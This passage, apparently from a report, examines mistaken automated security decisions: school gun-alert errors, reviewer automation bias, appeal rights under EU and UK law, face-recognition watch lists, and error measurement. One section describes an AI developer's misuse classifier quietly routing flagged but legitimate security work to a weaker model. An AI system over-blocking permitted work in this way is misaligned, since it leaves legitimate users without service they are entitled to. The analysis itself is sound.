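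A cancellation can also be wrong. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, a rule that would have stopped the principal's report. However, a principal who sees a student holding a gun has to be able to call the police immediately, whatever the alert system shows. The rule should therefore apply to the old alert and copies of its picture, not to new evidence. Officers responding to a new report would also need to know about the cancelled alert, so that they could judge whether the report contained new evidence.

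### A lockdown over a clarinet

In 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after detection software from ZeroEyes mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. The software uses a learned model trained on images of more than 100 types of firearm. Analysts at ZeroEyes' monitoring centre are meant to confirm every detection before the company notifies the school or the police. Jacobs concludes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check "apparently failed".

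The picture may have been hard to judge. The school's principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests the student might have been holding the clarinet like a gun. Analysts who see only a picture have little evidence to correct that impression.

The people who check AI weapons alerts have very little time. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that in some systems, the whole process of capturing the image, having a human validate it and sending officers reportedly takes less than five seconds. ZeroEyes told Undark that its analysts do not see live camera feeds and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. An analyst therefore starts with an image the software has already labelled as a threat, and doesn't see how the student picked up the object or what the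 student did next.

Reviewers need to work quickly because a shooting can be over in seconds. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds. The school was using Omnilert, but it did not detect the gun because the cameras could not see it. If the gun had come into view only as the shooting began, a two-minute review like the one at Kenwood would have been far too slow. A reviewer who takes five seconds is less likely to delay help, but also less likely to notice that the system has mistaken a harmless object, such as a clarinet, for a gun.

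The two schools also differed in the number of checks. At Kenwood, one group of reviewers let the alert through, and a second group, which worked for the district and knew its schools, stopped it. In Florida, ZeroEyes' analysts were the only reviewers Jacobs describes before the alert went out. A staff member who could see the student might have recognised the clarinet at once.

### How often do reviewers catch mistakes?

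Reviewers can fail because they see too many alarms or because they trust the system too much. These problems need different remedies, since sending reviewers fewer cases will not help if they accept whatever the software suggests.

The number of alarms alone can make careful review impossible. In the earlier example of an organisation with 10,000 false alarms a day, spending one minute on each would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the organisation has only five analysts, they have about 14 seconds for each alarm.

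For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people working in security operations centres, the teams that handle an organisation's alerts, and interviewed 21 practitioners. Participants described very high rates of false alarms that they had to check by hand. But they attributed most of these to harmless activity that the tool had detected correctly, such as an unusual action by an authorised member of staff. These alarms are harder to review because they look accurate, and only someone who knows the organisation can tell that the activity was harmless. The study recorded what a small group of analysts perceived, so the 99% in its title is not a measured error rate for the industry.

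Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) reports an experiment from medicine, where reviewers also judge images. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from about 82% to about 45%.

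Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A radiologist reading an X-ray also has more time than someone checking a gun alert. The results can't be applied directly to security, because the images, stakes and training differ, but they show that a qualified reviewer may add much less protection than one would expect from their skill. At Kenwood, according to the students' complaint, the software rated the chance of a gun at 90%. A reviewer who sees such a number before the picture starts out inclined to believe there is a gun.

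Trials with security analysts have mostly measured whether AI advice helps on average. Microsoft, which sells the Security Copilot assistant, published its own randomised trial of it in 2024. Experienced analysts worked 22% faster and were 7% more accurate with it. These averages don't show how often analysts noticed when the assistant's advice was wrong, which is what matters for an override.

Analysts may protect themselves from wrong AI decisions by asking for help with interpretation instead. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh et al., 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mainly asked it to interpret technical data, such as commands, and to improve their writing, and they generally kept the important decisions for themselves. The study did not measure whether they made better decisions as a result. Still, an organisation could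 encourage the same habit by having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's score. That takes longer, so it suits a decision to disable an executive's account better than a gun alert that needs an answer in seconds.

At Kenwood, the principal took a cancelled alarm seriously and acted on it. This differs from the usual alert overload, in which people dismiss alarms because they have seen too many. Reducing the number of alerts might still have helped, because there would have been fewer cancelled ones.

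### Is it better to approve actions first or reverse them quickly?

Some people regard prior human approval as the main safeguard. Rogers defended Omnilert by saying that "humans have to verify" a threat before police respond, and the Lawyers' Committee wants school officials to confirm independently that the evidence shows a firearm. Several of the research designs described earlier also require one or two people to approve the most disruptive actions. The case for prior approval is strongest where reversing a decision cannot undo the harm. Police released Allen after searching him, but his grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that the boy is now in therapy and avoids the benches where they detained him.

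Others argue that approval becomes a formality when a system proposes hundreds of actions a day, and that the organisation would do better to let the system act and make mistakes easy to undo. Companies that sell automatic containment tend to agree, citing the speed of the fastest attacks. A reviewer who approves everything adds delay but no protection, and the organisation may become less careful in other ways because it believes somebody is checking.

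Much of the disagreement is about how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how long a reversal takes. Suppose a system proposes 100 computer isolations a day and ten are wrong. As in the earlier example, each wrong isolation costs $5,000 an hour until someone reverses it. Requiring approval prevents the wrong isolations that the reviewer catches, but delays the 90 correct ones. The table shows how much that delay could cost per correct isolation before approval stopped being worthwhile.

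| Wrong isolations the reviewer catches | Mistakes otherwise reversed in half an hour | Mistakes otherwise reversed in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | $222 | $10,667 |
| 2 of 10 | $56 | $2,667 |

In the same example, an hour's delay in isolating a compromised computer cost about $44,000 on average. If that loss builds up evenly, a five-minute wait for approval costs about $3,700. Approval would then be worthwhile only if the reviewer is careful and wrong isolations are slow to reverse. These invented figures leave out reviewers' pay and any real threats that reviewers wrongly reject, both of which would weaken the case for approval. They also assume that somebody notices every wrong isolation. The case for approval is stronger when people don't complain or don't know whom to ask.

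The harm from wrongly sending armed police is severe and cannot be reversed, so human approval is hard to replace there, and the dispute is mainly about how to make approval quick and how to enforce a cancellation. There is more disagreement about whether to require approval for actions such as locking accounts and isolating computers, which are disruptive but can usually be undone. Automatic expiry combines immediate action with human approval, since the system isolates a computer first and the isolation ends unless a person renews it.

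An organisation can test whether reviewers catch wrong decisions by adding cases in which it knows the proposed action is wrong, without telling reviewers which cases they are. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because a 99% rate could mean that the system is right 99% of the time or that reviewers are clicking without reading. Repeating the test when reviewers handle 10, 100 and 500 cases per shift would show whether they catch a smaller share of the mistakes as the workload rises.

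A stronger trial would randomly assign comparable alerts either to approval before the action or to immediate action with a review afterwards. It would need to record losses from real attacks, how long harmless users stayed blocked, and how many wrong actions nobody reported, which researchers could find by rechecking a random sample of all actions. The results would favour prior approval if reviewers still caught most planted mistakes at high volume and attacks did little damage while alerts awaited approval. Fast reversal would be the better protection if reviewers caught few planted mistakes and staff reversed nearly all wrong actions within minutes.

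School districts can't run such a trial with armed police, but they could publish more about the alerts they already receive. For each alert, they could record when staff cancelled it, when each recipient opened the cancellation, and whether anyone contacted the police afterwards. A district with thousands of alerts could then check whether Kenwood was the only school where someone acted on an alert after staff had cancelled it.

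## What can a wrongly flagged person demand, and what does the law require?

Taki Allen learned why the police had searched him when they showed him the picture. Most people wrongly flagged by a security system learn much less. A supplier whose invoice goes into quarantine may get no error message and assume the customer is slow to pay. A shopper whose card fails sees "declined" and can't tell whether the cause was a fraud model, a hand-written rule or an empty account.

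The person harmed is often outside the organisation that blocked them and has no contract with the vendor whose software made the mistake. The block can also cut off the channel they would use to complain. For example, a bank customer whose login is locked can't use the bank's secure message page, and a supplier can't email a customer whose filter rejects the supplier's emails.

### What a working appeal needs

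Suppose a fraud model locks the account of someone who sells furniture through an online marketplace. The seller first needs a notice explaining that software decided to lock the account, when this happened, and how to contest the decision. The marketplace should send it by text message or to a second email address, because the seller may not be able to open messages inside the locked account.

The appeal route must also work for people who are locked out of their accounts. A public web form or a phone line is enough, but the marketplace still has to check who is appealing, since a thief who has lost access to a stolen account can appeal too. It can ask about recent orders before it asks for a passport, so that a wrongly flagged person may not have to give more personal data to the company that misjudged them.

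The reviewer needs to see the evidence and have the power to unlock the account. A support agent whose screen shows only "locked by security" can do neither. The deadline for a reply should depend on how fast the harm grows, so a seller who can't ship orders needs an answer within hours. If nobody answers in time, the case should go automatically to someone more senior.

Finally, the marketplace has to correct the records it has passed to others. If it has reported the seller to a payment company and a shared fraud database, unlocking the account does not remove those reports, and another company may still block the seller because of them.

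Under Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to answer a request, and it can take two more months for complex cases. That is too slow for many security mistakes, because a company's mail system could delete the disputed message before the answer is due.

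### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

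Whether a security action falls under Article 22 depends mainly on its effect and on how much a person contributed to the decision. Freezing a bank account probably has a significant effect, while delaying an email by a day usually doesn't. If a guard looks at a face-recognition alert and decides to remove a shopper, the decision doesn't appear to be solely automated. But the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply when a guard removes everyone the software flags.

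The regulation's introductory recitals also mention fraud prevention and the security of a service as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. A security team can therefore have a lawful reason to let software act first, but it still needs the safeguards.

The United Kingdom had almost the same rule until this year. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes the old Article 22 as largely prohibiting solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* summarises the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new articles apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026.

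When an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, Article 22C requires it to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. So a wrongly blocked customer in London keeps most of the old protection after the decision, although the company has more freedom to automate such decisions.

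According to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*, the stricter rule still applies to significant decisions based entirely or partly on sensitive "special category data". This includes biometric data that identifies someone, so software that compares shoppers' faces with a watch list is more tightly restricted than software that checks card payments. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has drafted guidance on the new rules, and Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* gives 29 May 2026 as the closing date for the consultation.

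UK law has also required organisations to handle data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. They must make complaining easy, for example with an electronic form, and acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, which is again a long wait for someone locked out of an account. The duty helps people whose cases fall outside Article 22C because a person took part in the decision.

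### Complaints to online platforms

The most detailed appeal procedure in EU law is in Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks but exempts most small firms. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, after a platform removes their content or suspends their account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone. Article 17 also requires the platform to give reasons for its original decision and disclose whether it used automation.

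These rules would help a marketplace seller whom a spam model suspended for breaking the terms. They would probably not help if the marketplace locked the account to protect the seller from a suspected break-in, because the lock isn't a penalty for illegal or forbidden content. They also don't cover a company's private email filter, because it isn't an online platform.

### What the EU AI Act requires

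The AI Act places duties on the makers and users of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as amended to 27 July 2026, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard, override or reverse its output, and use a button or similar procedure to bring it to a halt "in a safe state".

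Reversing an output changes only the system's decision, and by then a guard may already have removed the shopper. Article 14 has no specific provision for restoring a deleted file or telling the police that an alert was false. It gives the tools for correcting the system to the organisation's own overseers, but gives the flagged person no right of appeal.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires users of most high-risk systems that help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used. Article 86 lets someone seek an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation may reveal grounds for a complaint, but Article 86 doesn't oblige the organisation to change its decision.

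Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this check for police, border, migration and asylum work if it would be disproportionate. The rule may therefore bind a private company more tightly than the police, even though the police can arrest people.

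Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, robustness *may* be achieved through backup or fail-safe plans. A maker could choose another method, so the article does not require a last-known-good copy or a tested rollback. The requirements are firmer for systems that keep learning in use, whose makers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions and must deal with any such feedback loop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

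None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The "Digital Omnibus" (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed them in July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as remote biometric identification and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
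| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row matters most to people flagged by a private company. A retailer that installs a face-recognition system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may never have to introduce the two-person check. Security vendors constantly retrain models and rewrite rules, so companies and the people they flag will probably dispute which updates count as a significant change.

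### How far the AI Act reaches security tools

Ordinary cybersecurity software mostly falls outside the high-risk rules. The high-risk list includes AI used as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure, meaning a part that protects the physical site or people's safety. But Recital 55 of the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". A recital guides how courts read a law but is not binding.

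The Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026. They aren't binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*. The table combines the draft's examples with the Act's text.

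| Security tool | Probable position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software looking for intruders on a power grid's computer network | Not high-risk | It serves only cybersecurity |
| Cameras, radar or drones guarding the grid's buildings | High-risk | They protect the physical site |
| Matching a burglary suspect's face from a private camera | High-risk | The suspect takes no active part |
| Checking for banned fans at a stadium entrance | Not high-risk | Fans step up to the camera to get in |
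| A bank's fraud detection | Usually not high-risk | The Act's credit-scoring category exempts it |
| Software that monitors employees' behaviour for signs of theft | Possibly high-risk | The Act lists monitoring of workers |

The infrastructure examples come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, even the cameras count only if a government has designated the operator as a critical entity.

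On these readings, the Act's oversight rules would not have covered the Exchange Online quarantines, the Defender deletions or the isolation of QNET's computer. They probably wouldn't cover a gun detector like Kenwood's either, unless it was used to protect critical infrastructure, because it detects guns and doesn't identify people.

If one product detects intruders on a power company's network and can also shut down a generator, its maker can hardly claim that it serves "solely" cybersecurity purposes. Splitting the product in two may not help, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat connected parts with a common high-risk purpose as one system, including AI agents that work together. The Act's exemption for minor or preparatory tasks also doesn't cover a system that profiles people in one of the listed high-risk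 uses.

Security software inside a wireless device could be another exception. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* described a Commission document that treated AI cybersecurity components in radio equipment as high-risk. That report predates the Omnibus, which narrowed the definition of a safety component. The European Commission also says that AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Makers of such devices should therefore check whether recital 55 protects them.

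The European Commission's *Biometrics* page counts the burglary suspect as remote identification and excludes the stadium entrance, but it has no example of a shop that uses face recognition to compare everyone who walks in with a watch list. The Act defines remote identification by the lack of a person's "active involvement", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The shop looks closer to the burglary case, because shoppers may not notice the camera, whereas fans knowingly present themselves for a check. A retailer could still argue that customers pass a camera at the door just as fans do. If the final guidelines treated shops like the stadium entrance, shoppers would lose the two-person check as well.

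### American law and voluntary guidance

The United States has no general federal right to contest an automated decision, but some people can use narrower laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for instance, lets consumers dispute errors in reports that companies use to judge them, and the reporting agency usually has 30 days to investigate. Regulators can also act against unfair practices, as the Federal Trade Commission did over the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition. A regulator's order can change a company's behaviour without getting any particular shopper's case reviewed.

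Voluntary guidance recommends more than the law requires. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations have working mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose results don't fit its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for using them. A bank could do this by naming the person on each shift who may turn off the fraud model and writing down which checks replace it. The framework also recommends giving affected people a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. Nobody can force a company to follow these recommendations, though a customer can write them into a contract.

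NIST's Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST issued the profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Under the general framework, organisations should verify restored systems, confirm that normal operation has resumed and keep the relevant people informed. For a wrongly isolated computer, that would mean reconnecting it, checking that its programs work and telling its owner.

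The American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other governments' agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as pumps and turbines. The guidance recommends that people stay responsible for safety decisions, that AI systems be able to fail without disrupting essential operations, and that operators include AI failures in their incident plans. A water company could follow it by making sure staff can run the pumps by hand while the AI is off. The guidance covers plants that recital 55 leaves out of the AI Act, but it protects the plant's operation more than the people the system flags.

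### A shopper on a watch list

In May and June 2025, staff at two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester told Danielle Horan to leave. BBC News reported that the shops used Facewatch, a British service that compares customers' faces with a watch list of suspected offenders. Staff referred her to Facewatch without telling her what she had supposedly done.

After emailing both companies repeatedly, she learned that someone had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls on 8 May. Her bank records showed that she had paid. Facewatch acknowledged that a review had found no theft and said it had suspended the shops involved from using its system.

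The model had recognised the right person, but the accusation attached to her face was false. A more accurate model would have recognised her more reliably, and more shops would have thrown her out. She needed the companies to correct the record everywhere they had shared it, because the second shop removed her before anyone had examined the first shop's accusation.

In 2024, Facewatch's system wrongly flagged a woman, whom the BBC called Sara, in a Home Bargains shop. Staff searched her bag and told her to leave. Facewatch later acknowledged its mistake in writing. The watch-list entry presumably described someone else, so Sara needed a remedy that stopped the system from matching her to it again. Deleting a false theft report would not have helped her.

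Both women got an admission only after being publicly accused, and Horan had to find the evidence that she was innocent. Someone who had paid in cash and thrown away the receipt might not have found any. The shop could have checked its till records and video before adding anyone to the list, while the evidence was fresh and before the customer was humiliated.

### When an AI developer blocks security work

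AI developers run their own security systems, called misuse classifiers, to detect users trying to do harm with a model. In cybersecurity, harmful and harmless requests can look identical. A criminal and a company's own tester may both ask for code that exploits a known flaw, but only the tester has the target owner's permission.

When OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent some requests that its systems flagged as suspicious to an older, less capable model. A wrongly flagged user gets a worse answer instead of a refusal. That does less harm than a ban but is harder to contest, because the user may not realise that a different model replied. OpenAI's documentation said that harmless work might occasionally trigger the switch, and described notices in the product and a command for reporting mistakes.

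OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme let security workers verify their identity to reduce such interruptions, and companies could request access for whole teams. OpenAI still prohibited verified users from stealing data, making malware for use and testing systems without permission.

OpenAI expected the measures to affect only a very small portion of its traffic, but a classifier can do that and still obstruct many of the people who most need the model. Suppose a developer receives a million requests a day, 5,000 of them from legitimate security workers. If the classifier wrongly restricts 1,000 harmless requests, 900 of them from those workers, it restricts 0.1% of all traffic but 18% of the security workers' requests. Useful statistics would include a separate error rate for that group, the number of successful appeals and how long appeals took.

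Verified access would reduce the 18%, but only for people who can verify themselves. A student without an employer, or a researcher with reasons to stay anonymous, would still depend on the appeal. A verified account is also more useful to a thief, so the developer has to keep monitoring it. Verifying someone's identity also doesn't show whether they have permission to attack a particular computer, so an appeal reviewer may still need to ask.

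### Do explanations help attackers?

Security teams often object that giving detailed reasons would help attackers avoid detection. If a bank tells a customer that it froze the account because of four payments just under £1,000 to a new recipient, a fraudster could learn to make only three. In some cases the law requires silence. British banks, for example, can commit an offence by telling a customer about a money-laundering report if this is likely to harm an investigation.

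The objection is a good argument against publishing thresholds and rules, but a much weaker one against telling people that a block exists, because someone whose payment has failed already knows. Secrecy also gives widely sold products only limited protection, because a spammer can buy a mailbox from the same provider, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. A rule that one company wrote for its own network is harder to test from outside, so keeping its details secret protects it more.

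An organisation can limit the reasons it gives and still review the case fully. It could tell the supplier that it held the invoice because of a link, and ask for another way to confirm the payment page. The reviewer would see the score, the rule that fired and the domain's history, none of which the supplier needs to know. A successful appeal can release that one invoice without exempting the supplier's future messages from checks.

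In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person has a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The case concerned credit checks, but a fraud team could handle trade secrets the same way.

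Giving only limited reasons puts an innocent person at a disadvantage. The furniture seller can't point out that a payment was a refund if nobody will say which payment looked suspicious. The reviewer therefore has to look for harmless explanations as well as check that the rule fired correctly, and may need to ask the seller about several payments without revealing which one looked suspicious. When the reasons must stay secret and the harm is serious, as with a frozen bank account, the person also needs a reviewer from outside the team that imposed the block.

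## How can a correction be fed back without creating a new weakness?

A successful appeal may release one invoice or unlock one account, but the system will make the same mistake again until somebody changes it. Most such changes make the system allow something it used to block, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Narrow corrections are the safest, but they also prevent the fewest repeat mistakes.

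### Six corrections, from fastest to slowest

The table compares six ways to stop an email filter from repeatedly quarantining the supplier's invoice. The times are approximate and vary between products.

| Correction | Time needed | Reach | How long to keep it | Threat it may let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exception | Minutes | One message, or one exact version of a file | Until the case closes | That item, if the reviewer was wrong |
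| Allow-list entry | Minutes | Everything from one sender, web address or folder | Weeks, then renew or delete | An attacker who takes over the supplier's mailbox |
| Suppressed alert | Minutes | Every alert that matches | Until the vendor fixes the detection | A real attack that sets off the same alert |
| Moved threshold | Hours | Everyone the model protects | Until the next check of error rates | Every threat that scores between the old line and the new one |
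| New or narrower rule | Hours to days | Everything the rule examines | Until a better rule or model replaces it | An attack that fits the rule's exemption |
| Retrained model | Days to weeks | Every decision the model makes | Until the next version | An attack that only the old model recognised |

Suppressing an alert is often a poor way to correct a false positive, because it doesn't release the quarantined items. The filter may also keep quarantining invoices after an analyst has hidden the alert, without alerting anyone. Suppression can also apply widely, since Microsoft lets an administrator suppress either one alert on one computer or every alert with the same title across the organisation.

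Moving the threshold is usually too broad a response to one complaint. The invoice scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.90, so raising the threshold to 0.95 would let it through. But if 500 messages a day score between 0.90 and 0.95, and 300 of them are phishing, the administrator would be letting through 300 phishing messages a day to deliver one supplier's invoice. A new threshold makes sense when a large share of the messages in that band are harmless.

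Engineers can test a rule on old data before they use it. The payment company Stripe offers this in its fraud filter, Radar. When a business adds or changes a rule, Stripe searches past live payments for matches and summarises them, including the number that customers disputed. The summary shows the business whether the rule would have caught mostly fraud. The search is less informative about payments that an earlier rule had already blocked, since nobody knows whether customers would have disputed them.

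The fast and slow corrections work best together. An administrator can add an exception for the supplier today, report the mistake to the vendor, and delete the exception once the corrected rule or model lets the invoice through without it. People often forget to delete it because everything appears to be working.

### How exceptions become blind spots

An organisation that adds five exceptions a week and never removes any will have 260 after one year and 780 after three. If each exception expires after 45 days, only about 32 are in force at any time, few enough for one person to review in an afternoon. The software's built-in limit is too high to keep the list this short. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, for example, allows up to 15,000 custom indicators per organisation.

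Microsoft warns that exclusions and allow indicators create "a protection gap", and its email security team reports that overly permissive settings often let in spam and phishing that its filters would have stopped. In 2019, a mechanism in Cylance's antivirus software that was reportedly meant to reduce false alarms let malware pass.

An exception can cover more than the person who wrote it expects. In Microsoft's email service, an allow entry for one web address also covers variations of it, according to Microsoft's *Manage allows and blocks in the Tenant Allow/Block List*. An entry for a supplier's payment page also admits links to any page below it. This helps when each invoice has its own link, but is dangerous if strangers can create pages on the same site. Telling Defender's antivirus to ignore a program also stops another component from inspecting that program's network traffic. On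 Linux, a "global" exclusion turns off both antivirus detections and the alerts that might reveal an intruder using the excluded folder.

**Narrow scope** is the first protection. An exception can cover a single file instead of a folder, and ten finance computers instead of the whole company. The vendor can also limit what an exception lets through. In Microsoft's email service, messages from an allowed sender skip only the filters that check the sender, so the service can still stop one with a malicious attachment. Microsoft also ignores several older kinds of allow list when it classes a message as malware or "high confidence phishing". This protects customers from their own mistakes, but when the high-confidence verdict is wrong, an administrator has to submit the message to Microsoft to get it allowed temporarily.

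Each exception should have a named owner who can explain why it exists. If the person who added it leaves the company, someone else has to take it over or delete it. Reviewers tend to keep an exception that has no owner at every review, because nobody knows what would break if they removed it.

**An expiry date** makes deletion the default. Microsoft offers one that depends on when an entry was last used. *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries* (SehrishKhan, 2024) gives an example in which an administrator adds an allow entry on 1 July. The filter keeps classifying the sender as malicious until 29 July, and each time the entry overrides that verdict, the system updates the entry's "last used" date. On 30 July the filter starts classifying the sender as harmless, so the date stops changing. The system deletes the entry on 12 September, 45 days after its last use on 29 July.

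This design removes exceptions that are no longer needed, but it has two weaknesses. The entry for a supplier who writes once a quarter may lapse before the next invoice, as a reader pointed out below the post. More seriously, an entry remains as long as the filter considers the sender malicious and the sender keeps writing, so if the filter was right, the attacker renews the exception with every message. An organisation should therefore investigate any entry that is still in use after two or three months.

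Expiry also annoys people when the vendor doesn't fix the underlying mistake. In a Microsoft forum thread, *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, an administrator complained in April 2025 that emails from the document-signing service Docusign stopped arriving every 45 days, and asked for an entry that never expired. Another user replied that the filter was supposed to learn during those 45 days and suggested opening a support ticket. That was good advice, because a permanent exception would also cover criminals who use Docusign. Microsoft's entries that let a particular sender write in another domain's name never expire, however, so the administrator needs a separate reminder to review them.

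**Logging what the exception admitted** lets the owner check whether it has done harm. The log should record each item that would have been blocked without the exception, and somebody should examine a few every month. The "last used" date is a basic form of this log. It shows that an entry has overridden a malicious verdict, but not whether the verdict was right.

The list of exceptions needs protection, because an intruder who can read it learns what the system doesn't check. Microsoft's *MC1227621* (2026) announced that, from March 2026, Defender would stop storing readable exclusions in the Windows registry on computers managed in a certain way. Organisations that monitored their exclusions by reading the registry had to switch to another tool.

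Administrators used to have to submit a wrongly blocked message to Microsoft before they could allow its sender. In *MC1009923* (2025), Microsoft announced that administrators would soon be able to allow senders without submitting a message first. This makes corrections faster during an incident, but an administrator who skips the submission gives Microsoft less chance to fix the mistake for everyone else.

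### Why blocked items hide the error rate

When a fraud filter approves a payment, the company eventually learns whether the decision was right, because the owner of a stolen card usually disputes the charge. When the filter blocks a payment, there is no charge to dispute. A customer may complain, use another card or give up, and the company can't easily tell whether someone who gave up was a legitimate customer or a thief.

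Published error rates can therefore be hard to interpret. Stripe's *How we built it* (about 2023) says that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Out of a million payments, 1,000 would be fraudulent and 999 legitimate ones would be blocked. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be wrong. The true share may be lower if the one-in-1,000 figure counts only fraud that got past the filter, because fraud attempts would then be more common.

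Missing outcomes can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 466 accounts in one day. The platform had confirmed 81 of them as fraudulent, and counting the other 385 as mistakes gave a precision of 17%. The researchers looked at 20 of those 385 and found signs of payment fraud in all of them, which raised their estimate of precision to at least 87%. Their evidence came from the platform's own deactivations and case notes, so it wasn't fully independent, but the first figure was clearly far too low.

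Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that past data alone can't guarantee the current error rate. Suppose two worlds have identical records up to today, but every payment the system is about to block is fraudulent in one and legitimate in the other. The system makes the same decisions in both, and no calculation on the records can distinguish them. The company therefore needs recent evidence to start from and has to assume some limit on how fast the error rate can change.

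### Releasing a random sample

One way to get that evidence is a random holdout, in which the company deliberately lets through a few items that it would normally block. In an invented example, a payment company blocks 100,000 payments in a month. It picks 1,000 of them at random, lets them through, and waits for disputes. Eighty turn out to be legitimate, so it estimates that 8% of its blocks are wrong. The 95% interval for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is approximately

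*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

which gives 8% ± 1.7 percentage points, or about 6.3% to 9.7%. Of all 100,000 blocked payments, then, between about 6,300 and 9,700 were probably legitimate. To learn this, the company admitted 920 frauds. Halving the width of the interval would take 4,000 releases and about 3,700 frauds.

The sample has to be random. If the company released only the payments that customers complained about, it would mostly see legitimate ones and greatly overestimate its error rate.

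*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, explains how Stripe used such a holdout. It starts with a simple version that releases 5% of all payments scoring above the blocking threshold. In a made-up example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above the threshold, and the system releases 5,000 of them at random. Of those, 4,000 are fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Each released payment stands for 20, so about 80,000 of the payments above the threshold are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds score below it. The threshold therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

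Releasing the same share of payments at every score wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and the company learns little from releasing it. Manapat recommended releasing many payments just above the threshold and hardly any at the top. A released payment that had a 20% chance of release then counts as five, and one that had a 1% chance counts as 100. If the chances at the top are too small, the estimate becomes unstable. Stripe found that its measured error rate could jump when a single payment with a weight of 10,000 entered or left the 90-day window.

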